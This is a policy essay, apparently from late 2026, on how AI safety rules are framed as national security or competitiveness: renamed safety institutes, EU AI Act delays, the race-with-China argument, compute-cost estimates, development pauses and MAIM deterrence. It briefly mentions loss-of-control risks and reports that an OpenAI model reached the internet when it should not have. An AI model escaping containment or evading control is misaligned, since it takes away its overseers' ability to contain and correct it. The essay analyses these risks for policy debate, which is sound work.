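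By November 2026 the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and no permanent leader. Officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Critics fear that this will let politics affect the findings, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring in more money than the $10 million the centre gets each year.

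The third name was more purely a rebranding. In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" wherever the law allowed. According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, the order gave the new term the same legal definition as the old one, at least until officials propose another. Trump thinks AI has a branding problem, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). As a result of the change, Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence now sounds like a ban on everything the government calls SI.

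The House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, formed in November 2026, also combines the two goals in its name. A caucus is an informal group of members with a common interest, and it cannot bring a bill to a vote. Members can use the name to stress safety to one audience and innovation to another. They will find out how much they agree when they have to settle the text of a bill.

### Does a new name work without a new agenda?

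In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht argues that reframing safety rules to suit each party no longer works. In 2023 most politicians knew little about AI and were happy to admit it. An advocate could talk to a conservative about national security and to a liberal about big technology companies, and each would listen. By 2025 politicians had heard the arguments, thought they understood the subject and associated safety rules with the Biden administration. A Republican offered the same proposal under a new name would soon ask whether this was what the other side had wanted last year.

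In terms of the formula, the listener gives a large negative value to a consideration the speaker never mentioned, "this is a Democratic idea", and more talk about security cannot remove it. Leicht imagines a head of AI security asking Congress to limit open-source models when everyone recognises them as the former head of AI safety. Somebody will ask how AI security differs from AI safety, and "security sounds great to Republicans" is a bad answer to that question.

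Leicht therefore wants advocates to change their demands before they change their name, which would mean giving up some of their 2023 recommendations. Adding secure data centres and chip controls to the list had not worked, because advocates kept their old demands. Many advocates had also warned that treating AI as a security matter would speed up an arms race, and it is awkward for them to keep saying so while calling themselves security experts.

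The argument rests on a view of what motivates politicians. Voters told pollsters that they supported safety rules but did not rank AI safety among their top concerns, and neither party had adopted the cause. Safety rules were also too politically risky and economically costly to pass through what people in Washington call Secret Congress, the quiet bipartisan lawmaking on uncontroversial subjects. Leicht saw little hope that Democrats would make AI safety a priority in 2026. That forecast now looks wrong, since Democrats were preparing proposals against AI's worst harms within weeks of winning Congress. But they have openly taken up the cause as one of safety, so their change of mind does not show that presenting safety as security or national leadership works.

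The best reply to Leicht is the example of the two institutes. Passing a law takes a broad coalition in Congress, but keeping an existing office open may take only one minister willing to defend it. A new name helps that minister keep the staff and the tests without seeming to continue a predecessor's policy. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Chris MacKenzie, speaking for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, welcomed the continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name".

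Other safety work has survived in the same way. The Trump administration kept risk-management requirements for federal agencies that use "high-impact AI", in language close to Biden's. It also stayed in the international network of AI safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. GMF recommends that European officials who want to work with Americans avoid the term "AI safety" and talk about catastrophic risk, cybersecurity, children's safety or privacy instead.

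This reply is weak because neither institute changed only its name. The British institute dropped its work on bias, while the American one dropped fairness and began resisting foreign regulation. Both made the kind of concession that Leicht says a successful renaming requires, though governments chose it rather than advocates. And when the Trump administration finally acted on frontier models in June 2026, it did so because the facts had changed. Models such as Anthropic's Mythos could carry out cyberattacks, which threw the hands-off policy into disarray, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Leicht looks right about new laws but too pessimistic about existing offices.

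### Does talk of security lower the standard of safety?

Leicht worries that the security frame will fail, while Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, worry that it will succeed and change what people mean by "safe".

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, start from the risk threshold, the level of risk above which somebody has to act. Engineers can measure a risk, but they cannot determine from measurement alone how much of it people should accept in return for a benefit. Khlaaf and Myers West go back to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found modern risk analysis. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, roughly the risk people accept in ordinary life.

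Starr also saw that the answer depends on how a society counts harm. It can add up the total, so that 365 people who each lose a day to injury count the same as one person who loses a year, or it can treat the one person's lost year as worse. Starr thought armies and autocracies rely heavily on totals, while democracies use a mixture. On this view, experts in a democracy only measure the risk, and elected officials decide what to tolerate.

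Governments have not agreed on any such thresholds for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have set their own, and that the supposed arms race with China gives them a reason to tolerate more risk. If losing the race would be a disaster, almost any harm from moving quickly looks small by comparison. They call the result "safety revisionism", in which developers keep the terms of safety engineering, such as "red-teaming" and "safety case" (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use), but drop the requirements that used to come with them. An army could then come to depend on unreliable models that an enemy can exploit, which would make the country less secure.

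NATO's policy is an example of the shift they fear. Kraus reports that in 2025 the alliance published a plan to bring new technologies into use within 24 months of identifying a need, and that it described "some acquisition and procedural risks" as an inherent part of rapid adoption.

However, Khlaaf and Myers West are mainly concerned with AI in weapons, defence systems and critical infrastructure. A law that makes companies test models before release is a different matter, but the history they recount suggests how to defend it. Starr's demanding methods came out of a nuclear arms race, and military engineering standards are among the established rules that Khlaaf and Myers West want AI developers to obey. So security officials can be very strict about safety, depending on which danger they have in mind. The risk that a thief or terrorist gets hold of a model is a reason for more testing,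 while the risk that China gets the model first is a reason to hurry. The British institute took the first view and added a team to its testing programme.

American policy in 2026 better supports the part of their argument about who decides. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity that creates a category of "covered frontier models" with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, decides which models qualify. Developers take part voluntarily, and the order states that it does not authorise compulsory licences, according to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026).

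The benchmark for the category is classified for a sound reason: an adversary who knew the tests could work out which attacks the government can detect. But Hickok (2026) objects in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that the order includes no unclassified report to Congress, no role for Congress's auditors and no public access to the criteria or results. Khlaaf and Myers West predicted lower thresholds, but outsiders cannot tell whether the threshold is low or high while the benchmark is secret.

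CAISI stopped publishing its assessments while officials put the order into effect. Security concerns had persuaded a reluctant administration to examine dangerous models more closely, but had also led it to withhold the results from the public. Some safety advocates might accept that trade-off, but without published results it is much harder for them to show that a particular model needs stricter rules.

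### Europe: from selling point to burden

The European Union mostly defended its rules as good for business. In February 2020 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, promised "excellence and trust" in a White Paper on AI. The Commission argued that a lack of trust was slowing the adoption of AI and that clear rules would speed it up by building trust. Europe could then make "trustworthy AI" its speciality.

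This frame includes a prediction that safety rules will help European firms compete. People who support a rule for that reason, rather than because it prevents deaths, have to look at the firms' sales figures. If the firms fall behind, the same reasoning counts against the rule.

France reversed its position on regulating general-purpose AI models before the EU had finished its AI Act. In 2022 it proposed extending the act to these models. In late 2023 it joined Germany and Italy in asking for voluntary self-regulation instead, so that European companies could compete in what the three governments called "the global race of AI". In between, the French start-up Mistral had raised €105 million. Its co-founder Cédric O, a former digital minister under President Emmanuel Macron, warned that high compliance costs could kill the company. Kraus points out that Trump's election cannot explain the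 reversal, which came a year earlier.

The AI Act became law in 2024 and included duties for general-purpose models. That September, Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, published a report on European competitiveness at the Commission's request. He counted around 100 EU laws focused on technology and argued that the regulatory approach was hampering innovation. One of his examples was the AI Act's extra duties for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Draghi's report shared the White Paper's goal of a competitive European AI industry but presented rules as an obstacle to that goal rather than a means of achieving it.

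In early 2025 the Commission withdrew a planned directive on liability for harm caused by AI. Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in applying the AI Act, and in September 2025 Draghi asked for a pause only for the rules on high-risk systems, meaning AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit and critical infrastructure. Two months later the Commission proposed a delay as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws.

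Under the original act, most high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission's proposal allowed a delay until December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to make those dates fixed. The delay takes legal effect only once both institutions formally adopt the text and the EU publishes it. Until then, the August 2026 date stands.

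Besides concerns about competitiveness, the delay happened because the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late. Even a strong supporter of the act might hesitate to enforce duties that nobody had fully defined. The delay does not affect the duties on general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025 and include the rules on severe risks from the most capable models. The competitiveness argument has therefore weakened the European rules on everyday uses of AI more than those on catastrophic risk, even though Draghi had criticised the latter by name.

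### The race with China as an argument against rules

American companies have used the security argument against regulation more directly, by claiming that rules at home help China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces this claim to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg testified before the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data. He said the United States would fall behind Chinese competitors if it restricted work on technologies such as facial recognition.

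Opponents used the same argument in 2024 against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 the American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, ran advertisements about the race, and its chief executive said that a patchwork of state laws would give China "an opportunity to surge ahead". That August, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a political fund, Leading the Future, which raised over $100 million. The policies it opposes include those that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

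OpenAI's submission to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mentions China more than 30 times and cites it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. OpenAI had made a similar argument before. In 2017, Sam Altman, now its chief executive, told American intelligence officials that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for AI as capable as humans, and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch.

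This is good evidence that companies used the argument, but much weaker evidence that it determined any outcome. California's legislature passed SB 1047 despite the campaign. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but his main stated objection was that the bill singled out models by size and cost instead of by how people used them. Some executives also surely believe what they say about China. Transformer has a stake of its own, which it discloses. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving, concentrates on catastrophic risks and has close links with Anthropic.

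People concerned about AI safety helped promote the idea of an AI race with China, which companies now use to argue against them. Under Biden, officials and researchers who worried about very advanced AI argued that the United States had to reach it before China, and they used this to justify strict controls on chip exports. Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a similar case. The Trump administration also saw a race with China, but concluded that American companies needed fewer rules. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said it proved Trump right to cancel Biden's executive order on AI, which he said had "hamstrung" American companies. People who accept that the country is in a race may decide to slow the rival down, but they may also decide to remove every obstacle at home.

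One response is to deny that such a race exists. According to Transformer, China's main plan for AI concentrates on spreading AI through ordinary industries and does not mention human-level AI. This is useful information, but a hawk would have to give up a belief to accept it, which is harder than changing an emphasis.

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, takes the other route, accepting national security as the goal and arguing that deregulation fails to serve it. Abiri calls the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race the "Regulation Sacrifice", and identifies three assumptions behind it:

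- A lead gained through speed will last. Abiri replies that the measured performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine per cent to two in thirteen months.
- Rules slow innovation down. Abiri holds that clear rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty, although how far they do so is disputed.
- Being ahead without safeguards makes a country safer. Abiri argues that it exposes the country to machine-made propaganda and cyberattacks in the near term, to easier biological weapons after that, and eventually to systems that nobody can control.

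The title plays on mutually assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that neither side could survive a nuclear war. Each country drops its safeguards for fear that the other will get ahead, and both end up in more danger, with no lasting lead.

The way out depends on which of Abiri's points are right. If dropping the rules brings a real but brief advantage, each country is tempted to drop them whatever the other does, and only an agreement between the two would help. If all three assumptions are false, no agreement is necessary, because a country that keeps its rules is better off even when its rival has none. It is much easier to persuade a China hawk of the second position, because it does not require trusting Beijing.

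Abiri's argument is weakest where it infers that a small gap is unimportant. Some of the officials who shaped Biden's policy believed that whoever first built human-level AI could turn a short lead into permanent dominance. If they were right, a few months might matter enormously, however quickly ordinary capabilities spread. But a government that believed this would also be racing to build the system it was least sure of controlling, so the tests would be more valuable too.

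## Whether safety rules cost a country its lead

A safety advocate who wants a China hawk's vote has to persuade the hawk that safety rules won't help China catch up. That argument needs four premises:

- The country has a lead over its rivals.
- The proposed rules use up little of that lead.
- Other policies, especially on chip exports, change the lead much more.
- Safety measures also help the country compete, because people adopt safer systems sooner or because the same precautions stop rivals from stealing the technology.

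By most estimates, the United States has a technical lead in AI. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese models about six or seven months behind. Britain and the European Union have no such lead, so their governments need a different argument linking safety rules to competitiveness, such as the European Commission's old claim that trust speeds up adoption.

A hawk may reply that models are only part of the competition. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States and trains many engineers. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, answers that electricity can't replace missing chips, and that 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019 were still at one in 2025. These answers are about who builds the best models, so they won't reassure a hawk who worries about drones and factories.

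### Scott Alexander's estimate

In 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander quantified the argument in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He starts from compute, the processing power used to train and run AI. The United States had about ten times as much as China, which he equates to a lead of one to two years.

Alexander next estimates the cost of complying with rules like SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act, starting with tests for dangerous abilities. He estimates that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that run such tests, had annual budgets of roughly $5 million and $15 million, so he allows $25 million for a company. He expected GPT-6 to cost at least $25 billion to train, which would put testing at about 0.1% of the training cost. People at AI companies told him that staff, complexity and delay would matter more than the tests,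 and suggested 1% overall. He adds perhaps another 1% for the requirements he expected next, outside audits and chips that report their location.

If an American developer can afford a training run 10 times as large as China's biggest, rules that raise the cost of training by 2% would reduce that to about 9.8 times (10 ÷ 1.02).

For comparison, Alexander uses projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of how much compute the United States and China would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China without chip smuggling, 10 times as much with smuggling at the usual rate, and only about twice as much if Washington allowed direct sales of advanced chips to China.

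The table converts these ratios into time, on the assumption that each doubling of compute adds the same number of months to a lead and that a tenfold advantage equals one to two years.

| Case | American compute advantage | Time lost from the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules add 2% to training costs | 9.8 times | 3–6 days |
| Safety rules add 10% | 9.1 times | 2–4 weeks |
| Safety rules double the cost | 5 times | 4–7 months |
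| Direct sales of advanced chips to China | 2 times | 8–17 months |

The middle rows matter because Alexander concedes that a rule's true cost could be 10%, and that ten such rules together might decide a close race. The last row exaggerates the immediate effect of chip sales because the tenfold figure covers all the compute each country has, while the twofold figure covers only what it adds in a year. The loss would therefore build up over several years.

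Comparing safety rules with chip sales is a good test of whether an opponent is consistent. Some people say that chip shortages make Chinese developers stronger by forcing them to be efficient. Alexander asks them whether America should pass very expensive safety rules to strengthen its own developers, and says they quickly lose interest in the theory. But the comparison doesn't show that the rules are worth having, because a country could refuse both to sell the chips and to pass the rules.

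Alexander's estimate also covers only rules on the developers of large models. He thinks China's best chance is in applications, the use of AI in places such as factories, hospitals and armies. Colorado's 2024 AI law requires institutions that use AI for decisions to assess that AI for discrimination every year, and Alexander thinks such duties could discourage thousands of small users in ways that nobody can measure in compute. A coalition that wins votes by adding these duties to a safety bill cannot rely on his 2% estimate.

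### Krishnan's reply

The writer Rohit Krishnan accepts most of these points in Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* but rejects the conclusion. His main objection is that a company can't keep compliance separate from the rest of its work, because engineers wait for approvals, managers avoid risky projects, and some talented recruits go elsewhere. About 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, work in its legal department, but Krishnan thinks the department slows the business by far more than that.

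Krishnan is a little unfair here, because Alexander had already multiplied the cost of testing by ten to allow for delay and complexity. But that multiplier came from informal conversations. The Facebook example doesn't supply a better one, because it gives the size of a department rather than the length of a delay, and most of those lawyers would be there without any AI safety law. Neither writer has measured how much a safety rule slows a developer down.

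Krishnan also doubts that the cost would stay small. Financial rules grew after 2008 and aviation security grew after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and governments rarely remove such rules once they have built an agency to enforce them. Alexander answers that light rules now might prevent a disaster that would bring much heavier ones.

China's approach might also change. Alexander says Chinese leaders don't believe in superintelligence and are content to follow a year or two behind. Krishnan calls this an unstable assumption. Liang Wenfeng, who runs the Chinese developer DeepSeek, has said he believes in superintelligence, and the Chinese state can move money very quickly when it sees an opportunity.

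To show how much depends on such assumptions, Krishnan lists five uncertainties:

- how fast AI takes off
- how hard it is to align, meaning to make it behave as people intend
- how many developers have the best models
- how much rules slow them down
- how soon China catches up

Five factors with four possible levels each produce 1,024 possible futures. Safety rules could be disastrous if AI starts to improve itself, the race is close and the rules cause real delay. The United States has time for safety work if its lead is durable. Krishnan asked Claude to assign probabilities to these futures but doesn't claim the results are accurate.

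The two writers are closer on policy than this suggests. Krishnan thinks chip embargoes are probably good and sees some value in transparency, whistleblower protection and testing before release. He reasonably wants advocates to defend particular rules instead of "AI safety regulation" in general.

### Does the lead come from computing power?

Alexander's calculation assumes that a model's quality depends mainly on the compute used to train it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, cast doubt on this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December 2026. He wrote that algorithmic progress (better methods of training and running models) has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

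Kaplan's data include Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, which predicted text almost equally well after pretraining, the first and most general stage of training. They scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The improvement came from later training, in which a model practises tasks and gets feedback.

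This weakens Alexander's premise less than it might seem to. Better methods could account for most of the growth in capabilities but little of the gap between two countries, if both soon have them. Alexander thought most advances spread quickly, by publication or theft. If so, compute would still explain much of the gap.

Compute also helps developers find better methods, because they need it to test their ideas. Kaplan still calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Some methods help mainly at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers, in which a design might make a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a large one four times as efficient. A country with few chips could copy that design and gain little from it.

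ChinaTalk cites a newer estimate by the Institute for Progress that takes copying into account. The top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. The institute thinks Chinese developers make up about half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. If that is right, protecting American methods and models matters about as much as controlling chips.

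Kaplan's figures cast more doubt on the cost side of Alexander's calculation. Testing that costs $25 million would be 0.1% of the cost of a $25 billion training run, but 10% of the cost of a $250 million run. A company's whole research budget is probably a better comparison, and testing would be a smaller share of that.

They also affect existing law, because some of the most capable models may fall below SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers since June 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

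### Can safety measures protect the lead?

Alexander argues that it is too early to say whether safety rules slow the United States down at all relative to China. SB 53's rules on protecting model weights, for example, also help keep out Chinese spies. Safety advocates want chips that report their location, so governments could one day monitor a pause in AI development. Those chips would make smuggling much harder in the meantime.

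Krishnan replies that developers already guard weights worth billions of dollars, and that theft did not seem to be driving Chinese progress. The evidence of copying has since become stronger. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed a campaign by Alibaba involving 151 million exchanges with Claude, according to ChinaTalk. But distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, works through the ordinary service customers use, so securing the weights does not stop it. A safety bill that claims to protect the American lead should address both weight theft and distillation.

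The evidence that safer systems win more customers is weaker. Krishnan points out that cars with seatbelts beat cars without them, and he regards much safety work as ordinary engineering that makes a product reliable. But if customers will pay for a kind of safety, companies have a reason to provide it without a law. Rules on catastrophic risk address dangers that customers will hardly think about when choosing a chatbot. These rules would benefit companies commercially mainly by preventing a disaster that turned the public against AI.

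### Slowing down on purpose

The FRONTIER Act's routine duties include publishing information, planning for severe risks, reporting incidents and accepting outside review, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). A developer can do all of this and still build its next model more or less on time.

Emergency powers also do little to slow AI development until a government uses them. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Companies would have to keep a working off switch, but they would lose development time only if the department gave the order.

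A deliberate slowdown is harder to reconcile with keeping a lead, because its purpose is delay. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment work and the security of its weights. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, no incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic will extend it if progress is unsatisfactory. Amodei still opposes a complete stop, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first.

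Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay, given that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If all six weeks came off that lead, it would shrink by 12% to 23%. But *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a much smaller effect on AI progress. Eli Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, modelled the delay, during which pretraining is on hold but Anthropic's other research continues. The group found that dangerous capabilities would arrive a median of two to three days later, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate.

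These figures measure different things, since Anthropic could fall six weeks behind a competitor while AI as a whole hardly slows. The country's lead doesn't depend on Anthropic's schedule as long as other American companies carry on. The delay doesn't slow AI much, which is why a hawk can tolerate it and why Lifland wants more.

Lifland expects more from waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. If it kept to that throughout the period of rapid progress, the forecasting model predicts that AI would become able to fully automate AI research about two weeks later than otherwise, and to do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei suggests for a law would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. That assumes the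 rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland admits is generous.

Five months is most of the current lead, so it matters a lot whether China would slow down too. ChinaTalk argues that it partly would, and compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind another. They copy American models, reuse methods that American companies have proved, and buy training data after the price has fallen. If American companies held back new models for six months, Chinese developers would have six months' less material to copy. But a company can still use a model internally while holding back its release, so the delay does little to address AI that speeds up AI research.

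Restrictions on compute would shrink the American lead, though by less than many people expect. If 16 times the compute is worth 13 months, each halving of American compute shortens the lead by a little over three months. One halving would leave about half of the present lead, and two would remove nearly all of it, unless Chinese developers also gained less from copying.

Companies that slow down alone also lose ground to competitors at home. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days in September 2026, after one of them reached the internet when it should not have, and later admitted that the pause had hurt its competitiveness. Agreeing to slow down together carries a legal risk. Four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI that month over an alleged agreement to slow down, according to Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026). NDTV Profit's *A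 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei had already suggested limited antitrust exemptions for cooperation on safety. A law that slowed every American company equally would keep them from losing ground to one another, but they could still lose ground to China.

### Superintelligence Strategy: when a lead is dangerous

Both sides of this argument usually assume that a bigger lead makes a country safer. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, disputed this in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They proposed a single programme with three parts:

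- **Deterrence.** If one country comes close to superintelligence, its rivals must fear that it will either dominate them or lose control of the system. They therefore have a reason to sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and, if those fail, by attacking data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), and they think it already roughly describes relations between the great powers.
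- **Nonproliferation.** Governments keep AI chips, model weights and dangerous abilities away from terrorists and rogue states, by tracking chips, improving security and requiring safeguards in models.
- **Competitiveness.** The United States makes more of its own chips in case it loses access to Taiwan's, brings AI into its armed forces, and makes it easier for foreign AI researchers to immigrate.

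The programme proposed by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang offers hawks chip controls and a stronger military, and offers safety advocates a reason for every country to stop short of AI that improves itself unsupervised. In their programme, competitiveness means military strength and secure supplies. They reject a secret national project to reach superintelligence first, because it would invite sabotage and could end in a loss of control.

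Most critics have focused on deterrence. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI progress is gradual and largely hidden, so a country may not know when its rival has crossed the threshold. The forecaster Peter Wildeford made this objection soon after publication, and it looks stronger now. If frontier models need less compute than outsiders thought, a spy who counts the chips in a data centre learns less about the work inside.

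Sabotage might also delay a developer by only a few months, since the developer can keep copies of its work and rebuild. A country that expects its rival's data centres to be better protected next year has a reason to attack this year. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND were among those who warned that the comparison with nuclear deterrence was misleading and that such attacks could escalate.

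*Superintelligence Strategy* anticipates part of this by recommending that countries make clear how they would respond at each stage, build data centres away from cities and allow some inspection of each other's projects. Hendrycks has since defended deterrence as better than the alternatives. But countries that could agree on inspections might also be able to agree on limits, and would then have less need to threaten each other's data centres.

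### Does talk of a race make agreement harder?

A government that tells voters it must beat China will find it awkward to ask them to accept a treaty with China. Chinese officials who hear that Washington wants the largest possible lead have little reason to accept limits that would keep them in second place. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race could be dangerous even if nobody was racing. Advocates who win hawks' votes for safety tests by talking about the race may therefore make a later agreement with China harder to reach.

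The usual reply is that a lead gives a country time for safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, so they need the largest lead they can get. On this view, export controls let democracies be cautious without falling behind. Amodei wants the United States to keep the controls while seeking agreements with China, and warns that an authoritarian government might secretly break its promises.

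If a few more months of research would make superintelligence safe, a lead of 6 to 12 months might be enough time to do it. Lifland thinks it will take many years, longer than any plausible lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. He would resume development only if China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

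People in Washington told Qian that the United States needed to be further ahead before it could feel comfortable slowing down, but nobody could say how far. Without a figure, that answer becomes a permanent excuse for not slowing down. Supporters of safety rules could guard against this by naming a figure in advance, for example in a law under which waiting periods begin once American models are nine months ahead.

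Extending the lead may also be partly self-defeating. If Chinese developers learn from American models, faster American progress speeds them up too. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar objection to Anthropic's strategy, arguing that a company that races to set a good example also encourages its competitors to race.

The White House often talks about beating China, but that has not ruled out all cooperation. In September 2026 it took steps to set up a hotline with Beijing for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei welcomed them. Neither country has to give up any capability to run a hotline, however, so these steps are weak evidence that the two could agree to slow down.

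Verification may be a bigger obstacle than language. Many treaty proposals rely on monitoring the largest computer clusters. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that if frontier models need fewer than 10²⁶ operations, smaller, unmonitored clusters might soon be enough to build dangerous systems. A commenter replied that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more than 10²⁶.

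### The Liccardo–Kiley bill

In September 2026 Representatives Sam Liccardo and Kevin Kiley of California proposed a bill that tries to satisfy both hawks and supporters of cooperation. It would direct the State Department and other agencies to negotiate binding, verifiable safeguards with China, covering tests, audits, incident reports and compliance checks. The talks would focus on loss of control, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and on major cyberattacks. The two governments would also set up a crisis hotline, according to IANS's *US bill seeks AI safety pact with China*.

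To appeal to the hawks, the bill tells the Commerce Department to seek protection against the copying of American models through distillation. It would remove legal barriers that keep American safety experts from talking to Chinese ones, but would forbid participants from sharing trade secrets, sensitive security information or anything that would help with distillation. Congress would receive monthly updates. The bill would also authorise $100 million for CAISI to develop common tests and verification methods. That is ten times the centre's annual funding.

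Liccardo compares the talks with Beijing to Cold War talks with the Soviet Union, which the United States held because lives depended on them. He doesn't ask hawks to trust Beijing. The bill also doesn't require American companies to slow down, so hawks can support it without giving up any of the country's lead.

The protection against copying matters a lot to hawks if distillation erases half of the American advantage. But by agreeing to it, the Chinese government would give up something that benefits its own companies. If American negotiators insist on an end to distillation before they will discuss loss of control, the clause that won the hawks' support could block the safety talks.

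## What surveys and message tests show

Most American voters favour safety rules for AI, even when pollsters warn them that the rules might help China. Republicans care more than Democrats about American leadership in AI. But none of the main surveys and experiments shows that a message linking safety to competition with China wins more support than a message about safety alone.

Surveys can measure the share of people who favour a rule (support), how much they care about it compared with other issues (priority), and how much a message changes support (the effect of a frame). Researchers measure the effect of a frame by giving different messages to randomly chosen groups and then asking everyone the same question. Suppose 70% of voters support the hypothetical Model Testing Act, 3% call AI their top issue, and a message about China raises support to 72%. A sponsor who knew only the 70% figure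 might expect the bill to pass easily and credit the China message for its popularity, even though few voters give AI top priority and the message adds only two points.

### An early experiment on arms-race messages

In June 2018, University of Oxford researchers tested messages about China on a sample of 2,000 American adults (Zhang and Dafoe, *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, 2019). Everyone first read that an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Three groups then also read a short news article. In one, a National Security Council official urged the country to invest heavily to stay ahead of China. In another, Elon Musk warned that the race could lead to a catastrophic war. The third paired a similar warning from Stephen Hawking with an appeal to use AI for the good of all people.

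Everyone then rated two proposals. One was that the United States should spend more on military AI to keep up with China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the country should "cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an AI arms race", even if it had to give up some advantages.

Only Musk's warning had a clear effect, lowering agreement with military investment by 27%. Hawking's similar warning had no such effect. The Musk result may be due to chance, because three articles and two proposals make six comparisons. If no article had any effect, there would be roughly a one-in-four chance that at least one comparison looked significant.

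The people who read no article had also heard about the arms race, so the experiment can't show what happens when a speaker first brings it up. It also included no questions about safety rules for companies. Its most useful result may be that answers to the two proposals were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05. Many people did not see competing with China and cooperating with it as alternatives.

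### Do voters choose safety over the race?

Change Research, a polling firm that works mainly for Democrats and progressive groups, surveyed 2,702 registered voters on 3–7 April 2026. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if the rules might make the United States lose its lead over China. More Republicans supported this position than opposed it. The public summary includes neither the percentages nor the exact question, so readers can't tell from it how large the majority was or how fairly the firm described the choice. The full data are in a portal that requires registration.

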